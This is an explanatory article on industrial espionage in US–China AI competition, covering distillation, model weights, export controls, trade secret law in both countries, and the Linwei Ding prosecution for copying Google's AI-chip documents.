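# Industrial Espionage and AI Competition Between the United States and China

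## How frontier AI is built and what a rival could take

Industrial espionage is the covert or deceptive taking of a business's confidential information, by anyone and for anyone. Artificial intelligence has become a leading subject of disputes between the United States and China over such espionage. A few companies in the two countries build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known in the industry as frontier models, and the leaders are only months ahead of the rest. A competitor that learns how a rival built its model, or obtains the model itself, can close part of that gap without doing the same work.

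The same capability can reach a competitor by different routes. An engineer can read about a technique in a published paper. A company can hire the person who invented it, receive files that an employee copied before leaving, or break into the rival's network and copy them. It can also open an account with the rival, pay for millions of answers and train its own model on them. Only some of these count as spying. Under US law, the test is mainly whether the acquirer used improper means, such as theft or deception, rather than how much knowledge changed hands. A researcher who changes jobs may therefore bring a competitor more general know-how than a thief would obtain, without breaking the law.

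### From chips to weights

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divided what a frontier developer must protect into the finished model and its three inputs: hardware, data and algorithms. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialized chips wired together in data centres. A rival could copy a chip's design over a network, though not the data centre itself. In January 2026, a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's own AI chips. But a stolen design is of little use without access to a leading-edge factory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the overwhelming share of those worldwide.

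Part of the training data is text from the internet, trillions of words that a rival can scrape for itself. The more valuable part is what developers pay for or make, such as examples that specialists write by hand, rankings of answers, and text that other models generate. In early April 2026, news emerged that hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies such material to leading US developers. Toner judged that much of it was probably usable for training advanced models. Whoever holds the data would still need computing power and a training method to use it.

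*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, including much of the public internet, through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in any passage. This gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model on particular kinds of problem. In one technique, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate high-quality solutions. In another, reinforcement learning, it attempts difficult problems whose answers a program or another model can check, and the training strengthens the strategies that led to correct answers. A better pre-trained model solves more of these practice problems, and its solutions can go into the pre-training of the next model.

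Two Chinese models give an idea of how much post-training can add. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion internal numbers, or parameters, in July 2026 (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Its October successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses the same base with substantially more reinforcement learning, according to Maier (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the new version 55 points on its main index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the leading American model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

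A rival could take the methods used in the two training phases. Toner called these algorithmic secrets, which include a model's architecture, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and new research ideas. Such a secret may fit in a single sentence, so it is easy to copy from a chat channel and even easier for an employee to remember and take to a new job. In 2023, an intruder gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging and took information of this kind. A rival would still have to find the chips and data to apply a stolen method, and a one-sentence description rarely includes the failed experiments that showed its developers when the method works.

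At the end of training the developer has a file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever has that file can run the model. Toner put its size at several terabytes for today's leading models. That fits, since 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and 5.6 at two. Getting that much data out of a company unnoticed is difficult but possible. A thief who succeeds gets the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs, and can modify it at will. Developers therefore generally rank weights above everything else they have to protect. The thief would still need chips to serve the model to many users, and would have only the version that was stolen. The weights do not contain the training data or the recipe in any readable form, so they would help only partly in building a successor.

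Some developers give this file away. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through interfaces the developer controls. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, so downloading them is not espionage, even though weights are what OpenAI and Anthropic guard most closely.

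Developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests to a model and receive answers. They charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. When K3.1 Pro went on sale, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. Cloud companies also resell access. When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and CNAS warned that Anthropic may see little or none of it.

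API customers receive a model's answers, not its weights, but they can use those answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. Google researchers described an early form of it in a 2015 paper, and developers now routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is over competitors who use it in violation of the source developer's terms. Toner was firm that distillation cannot reproduce an entire model. A competitor still needs its own chips, base model and training process, but the answers it buys let it speed up or skip some stages of that process.

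### The companies and the two governments

The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), all four of which publish the weights of major models. The electronics maker Xiaomi also ranks near the top in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

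Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorized distillation, meaning distillation that the source model's developer forbids. Its statements call for caution because it competes with all three for customers, and Moonshot offers a competing product at half the price. Its criticism of Zhipu calls for the same caution. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in its own account. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news portal ifeng, a Moonshot representative credited Kimi K3's jump in performance to original work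 on the model's architecture and denied that the company had replicated existing models through distillation.

Within the US Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Chinese models. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, principally in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. The Chinese government's role is harder to establish. CNAS, which argues for a stronger US response, describes the Chinese Communist Party as pursuing every means to strengthen the country's AI sector, and points out that its security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and others. Using those models does not necessarily mean the state helped build them.

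On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that the order sets the wording for federal agencies but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. In US official texts since then, "super intelligence", or SI, means AI of any kind, though researchers normally reserve the term for AI far smarter than humans.

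### What chip controls do to the other routes

US export controls restrict the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They are officially meant to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten US national security, and they work by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI). Chinese companies could still use restricted chips remotely (McQue 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*) until BIS (2026) issued a rule on 15 November against such arrangements in third countries. Because every stage of building a model consumes computing power, a developer short of chips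 gains more than a well-supplied one from anything that saves computation, whether that is a rival's better training method, a finished set of weights or a stock of answers that the rival's own chips produced. CNAS lists industrial espionage and distillation, along with smuggling, remote access and home-grown chips, as China's ways round the shortage. Stolen weights help only so far, because they also need chips to run on. The shortage also rewards legitimate gains in efficiency. The changes that Moonshot's defenders cite for Kimi K3 include a design that activates only part of the model at a time and a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one part of a text to another, that needs less computation.

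### The gap in late 2026

The gap between the two countries' models roughly determines how much time a theft would save. If a Chinese developer is three months behind, a stolen copy of the best American model on sale saves it about three months. Estimates of the lag from late 2026 differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days on 3 December, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave six to seven months in October. Both compare open-weight with closed models, which works as a comparison of countries only because the best open-weight models are currently Chinese and the best closed ones American.

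Raschka used a general index from Artificial Analysis that scores models of different dates on one scale, and looked for the first publicly available closed model to match each open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The leader on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag depends heavily on the date chosen, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, and about 52 on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling API access. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Chinese developers lead in open-weight models by about three months.

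Epoch AI's figure covers only cybersecurity. The top open-weight model on its cyber index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart cautioned that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the subject matter. Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, much closer to Raschka's result, and Chinese models seem to trail by more in hacking. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that when US and UK government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2 per cent on cyber tasks, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models. Other Chinese models did better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading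 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Timing also plays a part, though perhaps a small one. Epoch AI published its cyber figure on 16 October, nineteen days before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. But according to Maier, Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it, so the release may have done little to narrow the cyber gap.

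The size of the gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions and only four to six months behind on public ones. It dates from some time after January 2025 and its numbers are probably stale, but the pattern is still a reason to be cautious about any short gap, because developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not.

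All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. Raschka acknowledged that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An intruder who copied an unreleased model would therefore gain more time than the public figures suggest.

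## Where espionage ends and ordinary competition begins

How many months a developer saves by learning from a rival does not determine whether it did anything wrong. People call several different activities "spying," and the law treats them very differently.

Governments gather national security intelligence about another country's forces, leaders or strategic industries to protect their own. Most governments do this abroad, although they punish it at home. In US law, economic espionage is trade secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Trade secret theft is private when no foreign state is involved, as when someone takes a company's secret for a competitor or to start a business. Lawful imitation covers the legal ways a company can learn from a competitor, such as reading what it publishes, taking its product apart or hiring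 its former staff.

A House report on the bill that became the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 applied the single term "industrial espionage" to a foreign government using its spies against a company, two American companies trying to learn each other's bids, and a disgruntled former employee taking engineering drawings on a diskette. A federal appeals court quoted the passage in *United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024), when it upheld the conviction of a General Electric engineer.

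### The American crimes and the civil claim

The Act created two trade secret crimes, in sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code. Under the definition published by govinfo, the US government's document service, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, including methods, designs and code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The weights of a closed model and an unpublished training method would normally qualify.

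Both sections cover stealing a secret or getting it by deception, copying or sending it without authorization, receiving it knowing it was stolen, and attempting or conspiring to do any of these. They differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended or known.

To prove economic espionage under section 1831, prosecutors must show that the defendant acted knowingly and intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". The last term means an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. The maximum penalty for a person is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to the statute in govinfo's *Economic espionage*. An organization can be fined up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organization, whichever is greater, and that value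 includes the research costs the organization avoided. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, the maximum fine would therefore be at least $300 million.

Theft of trade secrets under section 1832 need not involve a foreign state, but prosecutors must prove more commercial elements. The defendant must have intended the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and must have intended or known that the theft would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum prison term is 10 years, and an organization's fine can reach $5 million or three times the secret's value.

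The General Electric case shows how little a foreign government needs to do for section 1831 to apply. Xiaoqing Zheng encrypted turbine files, hid them inside a picture of a sunrise and emailed it to himself. Meanwhile, he was building two turbine-parts companies in China and seeking money for them from local governments. He argued on appeal that espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. Nardini rejected this because the section mentions foreign governments only as the intended beneficiary, so the defendant's own intent or knowledge is enough. But the beneficiary must be a state or a body with the required ties to one, and thefts that benefit an ordinary foreign company fall under section 1832. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that in August 2026 the judge in the Linwei Ding case threw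 out seven economic espionage convictions for lack of proof on this point and left seven theft convictions standing.

The Economic Espionage Act reaches conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organization, or if someone committed an act in the United States to further the offence. It does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a US government body. Prosecutors can often also charge a trade secret thief with computer fraud or wire fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

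The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue for misappropriation. The owner must show that it has a trade secret connected with interstate or foreign commerce and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation includes acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. It also includes disclosing or using the secret without consent, if the defendant got it by improper means or knew that it came with a duty of secrecy. The owner does not have to prove a foreign beneficiary or an intent to injure.

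Improper means of acquiring a trade secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. The definition expressly excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition. The American Bar Association's handbook on the 1996 Act calls reverse engineering "uniformly accepted" even when the product contains trade secrets (ABA, *Reverse Engineering*, 2017). A developer that discovers a rival's training method through its own experiments, or by studying a product it bought, has therefore not misappropriated a trade secret.

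Courts can award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the taking was wilful and malicious. They can also issue injunctions, but these cannot stop a person from accepting a job. Any conditions they place on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

### The Chinese rules

China's rules on trade secrets between companies resemble the American ones. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which the National People's Congress amended in June 2025, protects commercial information that is not publicly known, has commercial value and is subject to confidentiality measures. Article 10 forbids obtaining it by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion, electronic intrusion or other improper means, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's National People's Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). A third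 party that knew or should have known of the violation is also liable. Courts can award up to five times the loss for serious and intentional infringement.

China's market regulator added detailed rules that took effect on 1 June 2026. As translated in China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), the rules include data, algorithms and code among the things a company can protect. They also list conduct that is generally lawful: independent development, analysis of a product obtained through public channels, and former employees' use of general skills and experience gained at work.

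The new rules probably matter less than this detail suggests. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026), a specialist commentary, points out that the rules rank below statutes and cannot widen them, and that companies have rarely used the administrative route they govern. In its 2026 review, reproduced in China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026), the US Trade Representative calls judicial enforcement weak and objects that a criminal case requires proof of actual losses or illegal gains. The office's job includes advocating for American rights holders, and outsiders cannot easily check such complaints because, as China IPR notes, China publishes little data on enforcement.

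Chinese and American criminal law treat foreign beneficiaries differently. Article 219a of China's Criminal Law, as translated in SLW's *China's National People's Congress Releases Translation of Criminal Law Including IP Provisions*, punishes anyone who steals, spies out, or illegally buys or provides business secrets for an overseas institution, organization or individual. The sentence is up to five years, or five years or more in serious cases. According to China IP Law Update, the key difference is that the Chinese law covers any foreign beneficiary, including a private company, whereas section 1831 of the American law requires a link to a foreign state. The trademark association INTA adds that Chinese prosecutors need not show "serious circumstances". When the article was proposed in 2020, the *South China Morning Post* called it a tit-for-tat response to American prosecutions. China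 IPR's *Proposed Amendments to the Criminal Code on Trade Secrets* (2020) acknowledged that retaliation may have been a motive, but stressed that the offence differs from the American one in structure and purpose.

China's Counterespionage Law covers the theft or illegal purchase of state secrets, intelligence, and other documents, data or materials related to national security (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). A 2023 amendment added the last category without defining it, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's commentary *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China*. A Chinese AI company's files could therefore fall under trade secret law, the Counterespionage Law or both, depending on how the authorities regard them.

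### Four questions and six cases

In both countries, the classification depends on whether the information was secret, how the taker obtained it, who benefits, and whether a state was involved. The table applies these criteria to six ways of acquiring a rival's AI capabilities. It assumes the taker is a private company unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Secret? | How obtained? | Who benefits? | State involved? | Likely classification |
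|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a published paper | No | Openly | Every reader | Makes no difference | Lawful imitation |
| Hiring an engineer who brings only know-how | General skill is not, but a specific method may be | By a job offer | The new employer and the engineer | Usually not | Lawful, unless the engineer passes on a specific secret |
| Building on open weights (Composer 2) | No | Under a licence or commercial agreement | The builder, and often the original developer | None known | Lawful; the dispute was over credit |
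| Training on outputs of a properly paid account, against its terms | The answers are not; what they reveal about the model is arguable | By purchase, then use in breach of contract | The taker, though the seller collects its fee | Not necessarily | Breach of contract; trade secret theft doubtful |
| The same through false accounts | As with the paid account | By misrepresentation | The taker | Not necessarily | Possibly fraud or unfair competition; trade secret theft disputed |
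| Copying closed weights by hacking | Yes | By electronic intrusion | The taker | Decides which US crime it is | Trade secret theft, or economic espionage if meant or known to benefit a foreign state |

Published information is not a trade secret, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. A Chinese military laboratory can read a Google paper under a state plan to overtake the United States without committing a trade secret offence. When someone takes information can therefore matter as much as what they take. Anyone who broke into Moonshot's servers and copied the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 30 October 2026 would have stolen a trade secret, but a week later the company was offering the same file as a free download.

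Hiring is a harder case because it is lawful even when the engineer knows some of the former employer's secrets. American and Chinese rules both protect a person's freedom to use general experience in a new job, but in AI that experience is hard to separate from trade secrets. If an engineer advises a new employer against a certain training method, that sounds like ordinary professional judgment. But it may also disclose the result of a failed experiment that cost the previous employer millions. Chinese rules expressly treat failed experimental data as potentially having commercial value, and the US definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover it too. The former employer would still have to show that the engineer passed on a specific result, which is difficult when nobody copied a file.

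Composer 2 looked suspicious mainly because its maker was slow to disclose its origin. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched the model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn found this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local server and reading the model's name in a request. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reported that co-founder Aman Sanger then conceded it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

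Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, and describes how the company trained it further. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large dataset that was mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks that imitate real sessions with the tool. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power.

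None of this was espionage. Moonshot had published the weights, and in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and described the use as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI. According to a user who quoted the licence in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the Kimi name. It is unclear whether that clause applied to access through Fireworks, and Moonshot did not complain about the missing name in its statement. If anyone had a grievance, it was probably Cursor's customers, who were not told what they were buying.

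*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites Composer 2 to argue that Americans apply a double standard: American companies distill Chinese models, yet Americans call the same practice theft when Chinese companies do it. The comparison is inexact because Cursor trained the published weights further with the developer's approval, whereas the American complaints concern answers from closed models whose owners forbid such use. Alpaca and Vicuna, which the commentary also cites, are better examples, since researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built them using text from OpenAI's GPT models. Composer 2 does show that an American company can depend on Chinese work and be slow to admit it, which counts against the claim that the borrowing runs only one way.

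Training a model on answers bought through a paid account with a rival developer may not count as trade secret theft. The developer sells those answers to any customer, so it is hard to call them secret, and the buyer paid for them. The buyer did break a promise about how they would be used. The US definition of improper means includes breaching a duty to maintain secrecy, but a promise not to train a competing model is not obviously such a duty. The buyer can also argue that studying a product's behaviour is reverse engineering. The developer can reply that large numbers of answers reveal how it trained the model to reason, which it does keep secret. Either way, the developer can close the account and sue for breach of contract.

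Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using false accounts. US trade secret law lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so using such accounts makes the conduct resemble trade secret theft in that one respect, but the model's answers are no less public. A prosecutor might have a stronger case for wire fraud, which does not require a trade secret.

Article 13 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law may fit more closely. It forbids companies to use fraud or circumvent technical controls to obtain or use data that another company lawfully holds, if this harms the other company and disrupts market competition. However, China IP Law Update criticized the law's 2025 amendment for giving no guidance on distillation. An American developer that sells nothing in China might also struggle to show that the conduct disrupted competition there.

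When model weights are hacked, both the secrecy of the weights and the means of getting them point to theft, so the only open question is how serious the crime was. Under American law, secrecy and means determine whether there was a theft, and a link to a foreign state determines how serious it was. Political arguments often run in the opposite order, starting from the fact that a Chinese company benefited and inferring that it must have stolen something. That inference can easily be wrong for the cases in the first five rows of the table.

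### The same theft with a different taker

Suppose an employee of one AI company breaks into an American developer's servers and copies the weights of an unreleased model, and the employer builds a product on them. If the employer is American, this is theft of trade secrets under section 1832, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the developer can sue.

If the company and its employee were Chinese, with no state ownership or control, and everything else stayed the same, the crime would still be theft under section 1832, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Copying files from servers in the United States would very likely count as an act committed there, so the Act would apply. But the American authorities might never arrest the thief. Zheng's nephew and alleged co-conspirator, who lives in China, was still a fugitive when the appeals court ruled. The nationality of the beneficiary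 matters more under Chinese law. If a Chinese developer's secrets were stolen for an American rival instead of a Chinese one, the case would fall under the separate offence in Article 219a rather than the ordinary trade secret offence.

It is hard to see how the recipient's nationality changes the wrong itself, since the developer loses the same file through the same deception. People who think the Chinese theft is worse are usually worried about its consequences, especially the chance that the model will strengthen a rival's armed forces. That concern is serious, but it depends on what the recipient does with the weights, and nationality is only a rough guide to that.

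If a ministry controls the Chinese company and the thief knows it, the same theft falls under section 1831, even if the ministry neither ordered it nor knew about it. The maximum prison sentence rises to fifteen years, and prosecutors no longer have to show that the thief intended to injure the owner or produce an economic benefit. If the thief did not know who controlled the company and did not intend to help the Chinese state, the theft would still fall under section 1832, although the state would gain just as much.

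The moral effect of state involvement is less clear. It can make the theft worse, because a private company has little recourse against a foreign government and a state can put a model to military use. But a state may have an excuse that a company lacks, because it is responsible for protecting its citizens and may need to know what a rival's most powerful systems can do. That excuse is much weaker if the state gives the weights to a favoured company to sell.

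If a US intelligence agency copied an unreleased Chinese model in an operation otherwise lawful under American law, neither section would apply. In China, the same operation could be a crime under Article 219a, since the agency is an overseas institution, and could also be espionage if the authorities regard the model as related to national security. As applied to the other country's agents, neither country's law distinguishes much between spying to assess a threat and spying to help a company. The trial judge in Zheng's case told the jury that the benefit to a foreign government need not be economic and that furthering its national security could qualify. A Chinese officer who copied an American model only to judge how dangerous it was could therefore face the same fifteen years as one who copied it for a manufacturer.

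## Theft by insiders: the Linwei Ding case

The deciding issue in the best-known prosecution for stealing AI technology was what the thief intended or knew about a foreign government. Linwei Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files from Google while he was trying to start a business in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, but in August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, let only the theft convictions stand. Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied the files, but they disputed the value of the material and whom he meant to benefit.

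### What he copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that lets thousands of AI chips run as a single supercomputer. His job gave him access to confidential documents about these systems. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He began on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, and argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

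Those secrets concerned the design of Google's own AI chips, the systems it built from other companies' chips, the software that divides work among them, and a network card that moves data between machines. The seven categories in the indictment did not include model weights or training data. The files would have helped a company with many chips use them efficiently, but would not have given it a model. A Chinese company that could not manufacture Google's chips might still have learned something from the documents on connecting graphics processors, which Chinese developers also use.

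Copying and pasting also made the theft harder to detect. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that the method removed information the company's monitoring software relied on, such as a document's authors and original folder.

### Two start-ups and a talent plan

Ding had been talking to a Chinese recruiter since 2020, and several companies had turned him down. In May 2022, the month of his first upload, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu. In June, Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding accepted without telling Google.

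In August Yuan asked Ding about Google's internal document library and whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. This was roughly right legally, at least for general know-how, but Ding still worked at Google and had already uploaded nearly 600 of the documents.

By February 2023 the two men had a plan to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They pitched it to several venture capital firms, including IDG Capital and Sequoia's Chinese arm, but none invested. Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme and investor, for his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors alleged that he deceived MiraclePlus as well as his employer. They said he sent MiraclePlus a demonstration video of Google's technology and created a fake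 email account for a Google vice-president who was supposedly his referee.

Most of the evidence of contact with the Chinese state dates from the following autumn. In early November 2023 Ding reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had said it would co-invest 10 million yuan, and would provide computing power and project support if the founder of MiraclePlus took part in the company. He also met officials from a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. A presentation he circulated to colleagues on 17 November cited national policies on AI, and a slide for investors listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank among prospective customers. On 20 November he signed 7 per cent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment. A company document from the same month described experience with Google's computing platform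 and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In December he applied to a talent plan in Shanghai, a type of government scheme that offers pay, research money or other benefits to people who bring expertise to China. In his application, he promised to help the country reach an international level in computing infrastructure. On 14 December an internal Zhisuan memo set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

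Google had missed most of this. An investigator questioned Ding on 8 December about a later and smaller set of uploads, accepted a signed statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern at his office in California swiped his badge to make him seem present. The indictment describes a Google system for detecting mismatches between the locations of an employee's badge and computer, but according to The Wire China the company did not flag this one. At the end of December someone told Google about Ding's presentation to investors. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

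### The verdict and the acquittal

The first indictment, in March 2024, contained four counts of theft. Prosecutors added the espionage charges in February 2025. At a hearing that April, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June he let the espionage charges go to trial, though he called the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "dubious", Law360 also reported.

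At trial, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said of the documents, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

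Ding's lawyers asked Judge Chhabria to overturn the verdict. On 29 June he refused to order a new trial or set aside the theft convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, which was enough to uphold the theft counts. He left for a later ruling the question of whether Ding had also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

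Ding took the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in May 2026, described in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer from Ding's later conduct that he already had this aim when he took the files.

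To get around this problem, prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned from the start to make a company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the documents from his cloud account to his own computer in December 2023, when he was clearly courting state bodies. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen was a second theft. He added in June that prosecutors had never presented it to the jury as one, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

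On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that by late 2023 the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Ding's incompetence seems to have helped him too. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), likewise concludes that both the timing and a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

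### Was the judge right?

The weaker part of the ruling is its distinction between making money from a government and benefiting it. When a company sells a supercomputer to a state body, the company makes money and the state body benefits from the machine. Knowing that a state body will benefit is enough under section 1831, even if the defendant never hands over the stolen documents and acts mainly for money. If Ding planned to use Google's methods to build computing systems for state-owned customers, he surely knew that those customers would benefit.

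State-owned companies, public universities and local governments are ordinary customers for computing infrastructure in China. If hoping to sell to them were enough, almost any theft for a Chinese company in this business could count as economic espionage, and Congress would have had little reason to write a separate offence for thefts with no link to a state. This is a reason to require good evidence of a particular state customer, but Ding had a list of them by November 2023.

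The timing objection is harder to answer. Juries often infer a person's intent from later conduct, and a judge may overturn a conviction only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. Ding was also already planning a supercomputer in February 2023, while he was still uploading files. Yet the investors he approached that spring were private firms, and the published accounts of the trial mention no approach to a state body before the autumn, months after his main uploads. Zheng, the General Electric engineer, had sought money from Chinese local governments while he was taking his employer's files.

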